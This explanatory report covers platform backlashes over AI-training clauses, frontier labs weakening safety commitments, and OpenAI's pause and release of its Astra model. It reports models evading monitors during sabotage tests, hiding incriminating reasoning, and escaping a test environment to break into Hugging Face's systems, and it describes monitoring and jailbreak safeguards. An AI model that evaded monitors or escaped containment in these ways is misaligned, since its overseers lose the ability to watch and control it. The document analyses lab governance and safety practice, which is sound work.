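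An executive's assurance thus became a contract term within a week, much as Adobe's description of its own practice had in 2024. Etsy now promises not to train AI on sellers' work if the model is "designed to replace your creativity" or to imitate the items they sell. The word "designed" narrows this promise considerably. Suppose Etsy trains an image model to help sellers make better listing pictures, and someone asks it for a mug in a particular potter's style. The promise would seem to allow the training because Etsy did not design the model to copy mugs, even though the potter now faces the imitation she feared. Etsy's pledge depends on a model's purpose, which outsiders can hardly check, whereas Adobe's rules out training a whole type of model on customers' files.

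The training permission remains, though it is now tied somewhat more closely to running and improving Etsy's services. Partners and vendors may still use the content. Morton observed that the new sentence about them describes Etsy's intentions but does not expressly place the same restrictions on those companies. The licence is still perpetual and irrevocable, so a seller who closes her shop in protest costs Etsy some commission but cannot withdraw its right to use her designs.

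In one respect, the November terms gave sellers less than the October terms they had protested, because the revision removed the mention of their applicable opt-out rights. A contract generally can't cancel a right granted by privacy law, so sellers who had such a right presumably still have it, but they will no longer learn of it from this clause. Morton found that Etsy had still not identified any way for US sellers to opt out.

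This outcome looks better for sellers when compared with the October terms than with the earlier ones. Sellers gained a promise about copycat models, but Etsy now had an express permission to train AI that the terms before October had lacked, and it kept that permission through four weeks of protest. Ossman's remark that nothing had changed in practice may be true, but it suggests that Etsy gave up very little by making the promise.

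### The cases side by side

WeTransfer, too, only partly reversed its change in July 2025. It deleted the reference to machine learning 22 days after the date on the new terms, but kept a broad licence to improve its service. It also had little to undo, since the terms did not yet bind existing users and, by its own account, the feature behind the clause did not exist. WeTransfer has since dropped its promise to announce material changes, so users might get less warning if it withdrew the pledge.

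The table counts days from the first widely noticed protest or report where that date is recorded. For Adobe, it counts from the company's first public reply. For WeTransfer and Etsy, it counts from the date on the new terms, which overstates how long they took to respond.

| Case | What users objected to | What the company conceded | What it kept | Days | What stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
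| Zoom, 2023 | Licence to train AI on meetings | Training only with consent, then no training | Ownership of usage data | 1, then 5 | Pledge unchanged |
| Reddit, 2023 | Price of API access | Exemptions for accessibility apps and moderation tools | The price | No reversal | Paid access and licensing deals |
| Stack Overflow, 2023 | Missing data dump | The missing edition | Control over later editions | Under 30 | Dump available on conditions |
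| Adobe, 2024 | Apparent right to inspect files and train on them | Contractual pledge not to train generative models on customers' files | Adobe Stock exception, analysis of cloud files | 12 | Pledge in force |
| Stack Overflow, 2024 | Sale of access to OpenAI | Nothing | The deal | No reversal | No credit to authors for training |
| WeTransfer, 2025 | Licence that named machine learning | Removal of the phrase, pledge not to train | Broad licence to improve the service | At most 22 | Pledge still on the terms page in August |
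| Anthropic, 2025 | Preset training switch, five-year storage | Nothing on either point | Both | No reversal | Users must opt out |
| Meta, 2026 | Crawling of business websites, AI training | "Train" removed, then delay, then pause | Option to bring the terms back | 1, 8 and 13 | On hold; court orders in Norway and Brazil |
| Etsy, 2026 | AI training on sellers' work | Promise about copycat models | Training permission, partners' use, perpetual licence | At most 28 | New wording due on 16 December |

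When companies responded to a backlash more than once, their first response usually conceded the least. Zoom first added a sentence about consent, Adobe offered an explanation, and Meta deleted a word. Critics would have got noticeably less if they had accepted the first response in any of these disputes. It probably helped that lawyers and reporters kept comparing each new version with the last.

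### Why some protests worked

Press coverage can't explain the difference by itself, because reporters also covered the backlashes that failed. Newspapers wrote about Reddit's blackout for weeks, but Reddit did not lower its price. Coverage did affect when companies responded. Zoom's clause was public for four months before a technology blog wrote about it, and Meta changed its wording the day after Nieman Lab's report.

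Users' ability to leave helps a backlash succeed, though less reliably than one might expect. Zoom's customers could hold their meetings elsewhere, and Adobe's subscribers could cancel, though sometimes at a cost. Reddit's moderators could leave only by abandoning the archive they had helped to build. Claude's users could switch to another chatbot in minutes, but by then Anthropic's main competitors also appeared to train on consumer chats by default, so leaving would not have got them better terms. Meta is a counterexample, because it suspended its terms completely even though the complaint against it was that businesses depend too heavily on Facebook and Instagram to leave.

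Organisation does not explain the different outcomes either. The moderators behind Reddit's blackout were at least as well organised as Zoom's angry customers. But unlike Norway's publishers, the moderators had no trade association that could coordinate a court case within two weeks, and no legal claim that a court was willing to take seriously.

Court rulings can explain only part of Meta's retreat. Meta had removed "train" and postponed the terms before any court ruled, and it promised the consultation on the same day as the Norwegian injunction. The threat of litigation and the regulators' enquiries may have mattered earlier. The orders matter most for what Meta does next, since they would bind it in Norway and Brazil even after the press had lost interest.

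The explanation already suggested for Zoom and Adobe, that companies gave up clauses they did not need, fits most of the table. WeTransfer did the same. Etsy ruled out training copycat models, which it said it was not doing, but kept the broader permission, which it evidently wanted. Reddit, Stack Overflow and Anthropic did not reverse the decisions at issue. Reddit was about to sign its licensing contracts, Stack Overflow had already made its deal with OpenAI, and Anthropic wanted conversations to train Claude.

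Much of the evidence that a company did not need a clause is its own statement, made while it was under attack. A company forced to drop a clause has every reason to say it never wanted it, so the reasoning risks being circular. The evidence is stronger for Adobe, which had a library of stock pictures to train on, and for Reddit, whose contracts appear in a share prospectus. The table also covers only nine well-known disputes and omits clauses that nobody protested against.

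Meta's next draft should help show whether the company wants only prices and product details for its ads. If so, it can limit the clause to product pages and expressly exclude AI training while giving up almost nothing. Publishers have asked for little that would interfere with showing correct prices in those ads.

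## Which safety commitments have frontier labs weakened?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training and releasing more capable models whenever it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise, which is the best-known commitment a frontier lab has given up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made some of their commitments depend on what rivals do, and several labs have relaxed their limits on military use.

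### From threshold to safeguard

A safety framework consists mostly of if-then promises. The lab describes a way a model could contribute to a catastrophe, then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it thinks the danger becomes serious. It tests its models, and if one reaches the threshold, the lab must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, for the most dangerous abilities, before developing it further.

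Biological weapons are the usual example. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the lower of two biological thresholds if it gives a novice, someone with only basic technical training, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with what the same person could have done with 2021 tools. Testers have to draw out the model's full ability, for instance by letting it reason step by step or by keeping the best of many attempts, because careless testing will make it look safer than it is.

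A lab whose model crosses the threshold needs protection against both misuse and theft. It can limit misuse with classifiers, smaller models that read requests and replies and block dangerous ones. It also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any of the lab's filters.

Testing is the weakest of these steps. In a post explaining its 2026 changes, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases.

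### The pause commitment and its footnote

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could, for example, help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Higher levels were left largely undefined. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if its models reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready.

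Anthropic later called the policy a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes that sentence but also identifies what it calls an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, of October 2024, widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the pause commitment to be unconditional.

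Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024, it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time later that month.

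Anthropic gave a reason for the last change. The biological threat it had in mind involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) than through an employee stealing the weights. That is a reasonable argument about biological threats, but Anthropic still lowered the standard days before having to meet it.

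Anthropic also failed to follow its own rules exactly in four cases, which it found when it reviewed its first year under the policy. Anthropic (2026) still lists them on its website. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one domain, the tests were not designed to give the early warning the policy called for, and in another, the company had replaced the specified tasks without updating the policy. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. In three of the four cases, it responded partly by changing the policy.

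Nothing comparable came out of the platform disputes. Outsiders know about these lapses only because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found.

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. Several requirements of the old policy are now among those recommendations.

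| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general promise to pause; delay in two situations |
| ASL-3 safeguards, already in use | Required | Still required |
| Protecting weights from state-level thieves | Required for more capable models | Recommended to the industry |
| Threshold for AI that automates AI research | Two levels, the lower being the work of one entry-level researcher | One level: two years of past progress in a single year |
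| Written case that the risks of a misaligned model are under control | Required at the lower research threshold | Recommended to the industry, at the new threshold |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |

Anthropic gave up promises about future models but did not weaken any safeguard it already had in place. Some of those promises were close to taking effect. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold and the requirement to produce a written case when a model reached it. It was not avoiding the work, since it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 without being required to, but it could choose to stop writing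 such reports.

Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", where it expected to find the old requirements very hard to meet on its own.

### When Anthropic would now delay

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, the policy's term for one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

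In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then delay development and release until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument for its own model. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good. If only one competitor introduces a better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up but not necessarily a delay.

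Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of each other, and one competitor is careless. Neither of Anthropic's promises then applies, however dangerous its own model may be, because it is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. This is probably the usual situation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

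Later versions soften this slightly. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as any company is. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, goes a little further and says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where neither condition applies. That tells readers something about Anthropic's intentions, but nobody could show that the company had broken it. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026, according to the policy's web page (Anthropic (2026)).

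Anthropic also redefined its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026. The February version covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams build weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. The new version covers models that could stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists such a project would otherwise need, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. The new threshold seems to require more ability but less potential damage, so it is hard to say whether the change weakened the policy.

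### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic's main argument for dropping the commitment is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful lab stops while others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast AI advances, and the lab that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models and its influence over policy. An Anthropic executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

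The company also argued that it could not meet the higher standards alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND on protecting model weights, which found that the top level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company had also hoped governments would act once models reached dangerous thresholds, but US federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead.

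Williams and Freund also argue that a company may report a danger more candidly if it doesn't have to pause as a result. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it.

Critics saw this as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, says the abandoned commitments include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The most serious objection is that the pledge was meant for this situation. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had strong competitors. A promise to pause matters most when others are not pausing, because a lab gives up very little by stopping together with everyone else. If Anthropic meant to pause only alongside its rivals, it could have said so in the main text.

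The escape clause weakens both positions. The commitment was less unconditional than the critics remember, at least after October 2024. But the clause already allowed Anthropic to set the commitment aside if a careless rival caught up, and the company conceded in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge and used the clause when needed. Using it would have required Anthropic to show publicly that a particular rival lacked equivalent safeguards, and to press the government for regulation. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with the weaker safeguards and is committed to the stronger ones only once it has evidence about its rivals.

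Williams and Freund thought that alternative was worse, because Anthropic would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk. On balance, they prefer an honest change to a promise nobody would keep. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible alarm, and that a report in which Anthropic calls the risk high but defends the release will not get the same attention.

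Much depends on how other labs and governments respond when one company stops. There was little evidence of this in February 2026, because OpenAI's pause over its Astra model came later. The complaint about trust is easier to judge. Williams and Freund, who largely accept Anthropic's reasons, agree that the company let people think the commitment was binding and failed to correct them.

### What Anthropic added

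Anthropic replaced the pause commitment mainly with promises to publish. Every three to six months, it must issue a Risk Report on all its public models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

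Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment and safeguards. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, but that it will grade its progress in public. By April 2026, it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Promises about safety can conflict with promises about users' data, because a company that deletes conversations quickly has less evidence of misuse.

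A third goal was for Anthropic to build a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but it met a difficult target early.

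External review is the addition that relies least on trusting Anthropic. The policy requires it only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Since version 3.2, the trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) and also saw a private version and other confidential data.

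METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automating research. Anthropic could redact confidential material from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. No platform in the earlier disputes is known to have let an outsider check its training data and publish a disagreement.

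### Reaching the threshold

By then Anthropic had defined that threshold more precisely. Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to speed up further.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain (3 × 3). Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so one year at double the rate would have to bring the same. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this.

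On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the filing. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, it had said with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

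This was less than nine months after Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Under the old policy, dramatic acceleration of this kind would have required Anthropic to strengthen security, pause or invoke the escape clause. Under the current policy, it has to carry out its own plans, which include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for threats. It has to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are all careful.

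Anthropic did delay, though by its own choice. Lotz reports that it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced these steps, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Like the Zoom chief executive's "never", this is an executive's assurance that goes further than the written policy.

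### OpenAI's High and Critical models

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, a model's ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI scored each model from low to critical in every area, before and after safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was high or below.

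Version 2, of 15 April 2025, has only two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI won't release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

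For High models this changed less than it seems to, because under the old rules good enough safeguards could also lower a model's score to medium. For Critical models, OpenAI commits in each area it tracks to halting further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. The better reading is that the safeguards must work before development resumes, because the document elsewhere requires them to work during development. But read alone, the sentence would let OpenAI resume after only writing the safeguards down, and a company in a hurry might prefer that reading.

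OpenAI still explicitly promises to halt, while Anthropic no longer makes that promise in the same form. But OpenAI's threshold is higher. For AI that improves itself, one way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. The companies measure progress differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but Anthropic's policy should apply considerably earlier.

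OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to its usage policies and its rules for model behavior. The framework now tracks an area only if the potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mass manipulation of voters would fit these criteria poorly because it works slowly and its damage is hard to measure. Persuasive ability can therefore no longer stop a release under the framework, however persuasive the model is. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research, where they have no High or Critical threshold of their own.

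### The competitor condition

Version 2 also has a competitor condition, a clause that makes a safety commitment depend on what rival labs do. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

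These limits make the clause harder to abuse than a general right to follow competitors. The public announcement is probably the most useful of them, because reporters and regulators would see it. The requirement to be more protective than the rival matters less, since the clause only applies when the rival has been careless. The limit on overall risk is stricter as written, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself, and once a dangerous model is available, almost any company can argue that a second one adds little.

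Under both OpenAI's condition and Anthropic's old footnote, the strict rule applies unless a rival's conduct gives the company a reason to relax it. Under Anthropic's version 3.0, the strict rule for highly capable models applies only if the company is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful. If nobody knows what the other labs are doing, Anthropic's strict rule therefore doesn't apply, though OpenAI's still does.

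### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. If a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise tests. The option to take other steps made this pledge weaker than Anthropic's from the start. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This condition lacked the limits OpenAI put on its own.

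In its framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the framework's critical level. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe in a way Meta could not prevent. Meta's model would arguably not meet this definition if a rival's model already offered the same help, so the promise depended partly on what competitors' models could do.

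In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts grade AI labs' policies and practices on several dozen indicators. The institute campaigns on AI risk and organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so it is not neutral about pause commitments. Each grade also combines so many indicators that it is weak evidence about any one promise. A lab could drop its pause commitment, publish a great deal about its risks and still get a good grade.

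### Computing power and military use

OpenAI made its most specific safety promise in July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over four years. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

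OpenAI had not said how it would count the 20%. It may have planned to provide most of it in the later years, in which case it was not yet behind schedule when it disbanded the team. It also said other teams would continue the research. But the promise was meant to guarantee resources to people whose work earned no money, and by Leike's account they often did not get what they needed.

Several labs also changed their rules on military use. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies during a general rewrite, but kept a ban on developing weapons or harming people. OpenAI had not pointed out the change before The Intercept reported it. Zoom's customers similarly learned about that company's new terms from a technology blog.

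In February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons, which it had made in 2018 after employees protested against a Pentagon project. It cited global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead, which is the collective action argument applied to countries. In November 2024, Meta let US defence agencies and their contractors use its Llama models, although its rules still barred other users from military applications. Anthropic, which had fewer restrictions to begin with, had a public dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 over the restrictions it wanted to keep.

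### Revision or breach?

Judged in the same way as the platforms' changes, most of these were revisions.

| Change | Sorted as |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's late and incomplete tests, reported in 2024 | Breach, minor and self-reported |
| Anthropic's narrower security standard, 2025 | Revision |
| Anthropic's pause commitment dropped, 2026 | Revision |
| OpenAI's persuasion category dropped, 2025 | Revision |
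| Competitor conditions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 | Revision |
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Probably a breach, if the reports are right |
| OpenAI's ban on military use removed, 2024 | Revision, poorly announced |
| Google's weapons pledge removed, 2025 | Revision |
| Meta's exception for US defence, 2024 | Revision, for some users only |

OpenAI's 20% promise is the most serious candidate for a breach. OpenAI never announced that it was withdrawing the promise, so this can't count as a revision. It is uncertain whether OpenAI broke the promise, because the evidence comes from former employees and unnamed sources, and because OpenAI left itself so much room in how to count the 20%.

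Anthropic would have breached its pause commitment only if, while the old policy was still in force, it trained or released a model that the policy required it to hold back. Some critics would call ending the commitment a breach too, but no such model has come to light. Nobody can be completely sure that there wasn't one, because Anthropic's own account of the "zone of ambiguity" says the company could not always tell which side of a threshold a model was on.

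But Anthropic gave no advance notice of the revision. It promises to publish each new version of the policy on or before the day it takes effect, and it published version 3.0 on that day. Claude's users had nearly six weeks to respond to the new training default and could each refuse it, while the people the pause commitment was supposed to protect had no way to refuse the change.

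## Which safety commitments held when they became costly?

OpenAI's safety framework requires it to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. It first had to apply that rule in August 2026, to a model called Astra. It paused part of the work, held back its largest training run and released the model within a month. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on how the US military could use Claude, and the government punished it for refusing. Both companies accepted real setbacks, though it is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's delay the framework caused.

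### From the first warning to the release

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security controls, including isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because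 of cyber risks before.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads were still on hold.

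OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors now check the model's internal activity at every step and send anything suspicious to slower, more expensive systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

This monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference is running a model to produce output. Training also uses a lot of computing to adjust the model afterwards, so monitoring adds less than 20% to the total. If a run used 1,000 processor-hours for inference and 1,000 for adjusting the model, monitoring would add about 200 hours to the 2,000, or 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* overstates the share by treating it as a fifth of all the computing.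 The expense is still considerable for a company that trains models on this scale, and a spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass it directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after reporting the hold, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On 1 September, it reported the restart date and confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

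### Why OpenAI chose the higher rating

The rating rested partly on tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, but no ideas. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections and run code on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

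Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI chose the Critical rating, although it interprets its own thresholds and could easily have used those results to justify the lower one. It could also have argued that one browser and one operating system are hardly "many" critical systems. OpenAI did have something to gain, because a Critical rating advertises a model's power to companies that buy security tools. But it had to accept extra safeguards during development, which the lower rating would not have required in the same way.

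### What version 2 required

The table compares OpenAI's actions with version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which applied throughout. The Safety Advisory Group in the last row is an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. It recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership decides.

| Date in 2026 | What the framework required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Start on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Tightened controls and paused Astra work that did not meet them |
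| 18 August | Add safeguards during development if a model may reach Critical; halt a Critical model until standards exist | Kept its largest run and many Astra workloads on hold, continued others |
| 28 August | Sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Restarted the large run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | Decide the rating from tests and overall judgement | Confirmed Critical |
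| 3 September | Have the Safety Advisory Group assess the safeguards before release | Released Astra after the group and the leadership judged them sufficient |

The second row is the hardest to judge. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, so anyone who takes "halt further development" to mean a complete stop will think it fell short. On a looser reading, OpenAI only has to write its safeguards down before it resumes, so stopping only the work that failed the new controls was permissible. This reading is easier to defend for cybersecurity, where OpenAI refers to "standards" for safeguards. OpenAI was also still assessing the model until the end of August.

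The standard Astra had to meet is less clear. OpenAI has described many individual controls, but it has not told outsiders how well they must work at the Critical level. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, had criticized the document for generally not specifying the level of assurance required, and concluded that it therefore "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra release supports this criticism. OpenAI promised to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and its own leaders decided that it had, but the text contains no figure against which to test their decision.

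OpenAI had some good evidence that its safeguards worked. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with disallowed hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Four private firms looked for serious ways around the full set of safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

But OpenAI also admitted a weakness in one of those safeguards. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI relies mainly on training Astra to behave well and treats monitoring as a second layer. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in every setting.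 A cautious reader could conclude from the same evidence that the safeguards were not yet sufficient.

OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and restricted only its advanced cybersecurity abilities, first to a small group of testers and then to vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit (a small working attack that shows a flaw is real) with ordinary access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI could therefore sell the model to almost everyone while withholding the abilities that had made it Critical, so keeping the promise cost much less than a ban on release would have.

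### A pledge kept, or a response to a break-in?

Earlier that summer, OpenAI models undergoing security tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already slowing its research because of the incident when it found that Astra might be Critical. Axios reported that OpenAI staff had spoken about the slowdown at a security conference earlier that week.

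Some of the measures can be traced to one cause or the other. The two-week halt to reinforcement learning was mainly a response to the incident. OpenAI wrote that it stopped this training after the break-in to harden its infrastructure, and the halt extended beyond Astra.

The measures of 7 August, by contrast, followed from the framework. OpenAI announced them the day after it concluded that Astra might be Critical, and they set stricter monitoring rules for Astra than for Sol, which OpenAI rated High. OpenAI required monitoring of Sol in reinforcement learning and in tests that involved tools, and of Astra whenever it used tools. The incident can explain the rule for Sol, but not why the rule for Astra was stricter.

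OpenAI cited both the incident and the Critical finding when it explained why it had slowed down, so the hold on the largest run had both causes. It also told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The stricter treatment of Astra gives that statement some support, though a company would prefer to say that it was following a plan.

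The pause should therefore count as both. By the terms used for the platforms, OpenAI kept its pledge, at least on the looser reading of "halt". Nobody can know whether it would have paused if the framework had been the only reason. The incident had already interrupted much of the work, so OpenAI gave up less by obeying the framework that August than it would have in an ordinary month.

OpenAI did not announce any use of its competitor condition either, though it may have had no grounds to use it. It seems to want other labs to join it in any longer slowdown. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes "combining collective action among frontier labs with government interventions" to pace development. A few weeks' delay by one company is weak evidence about what it would do if its safeguards took a year to build.

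### The unfinished rewrite

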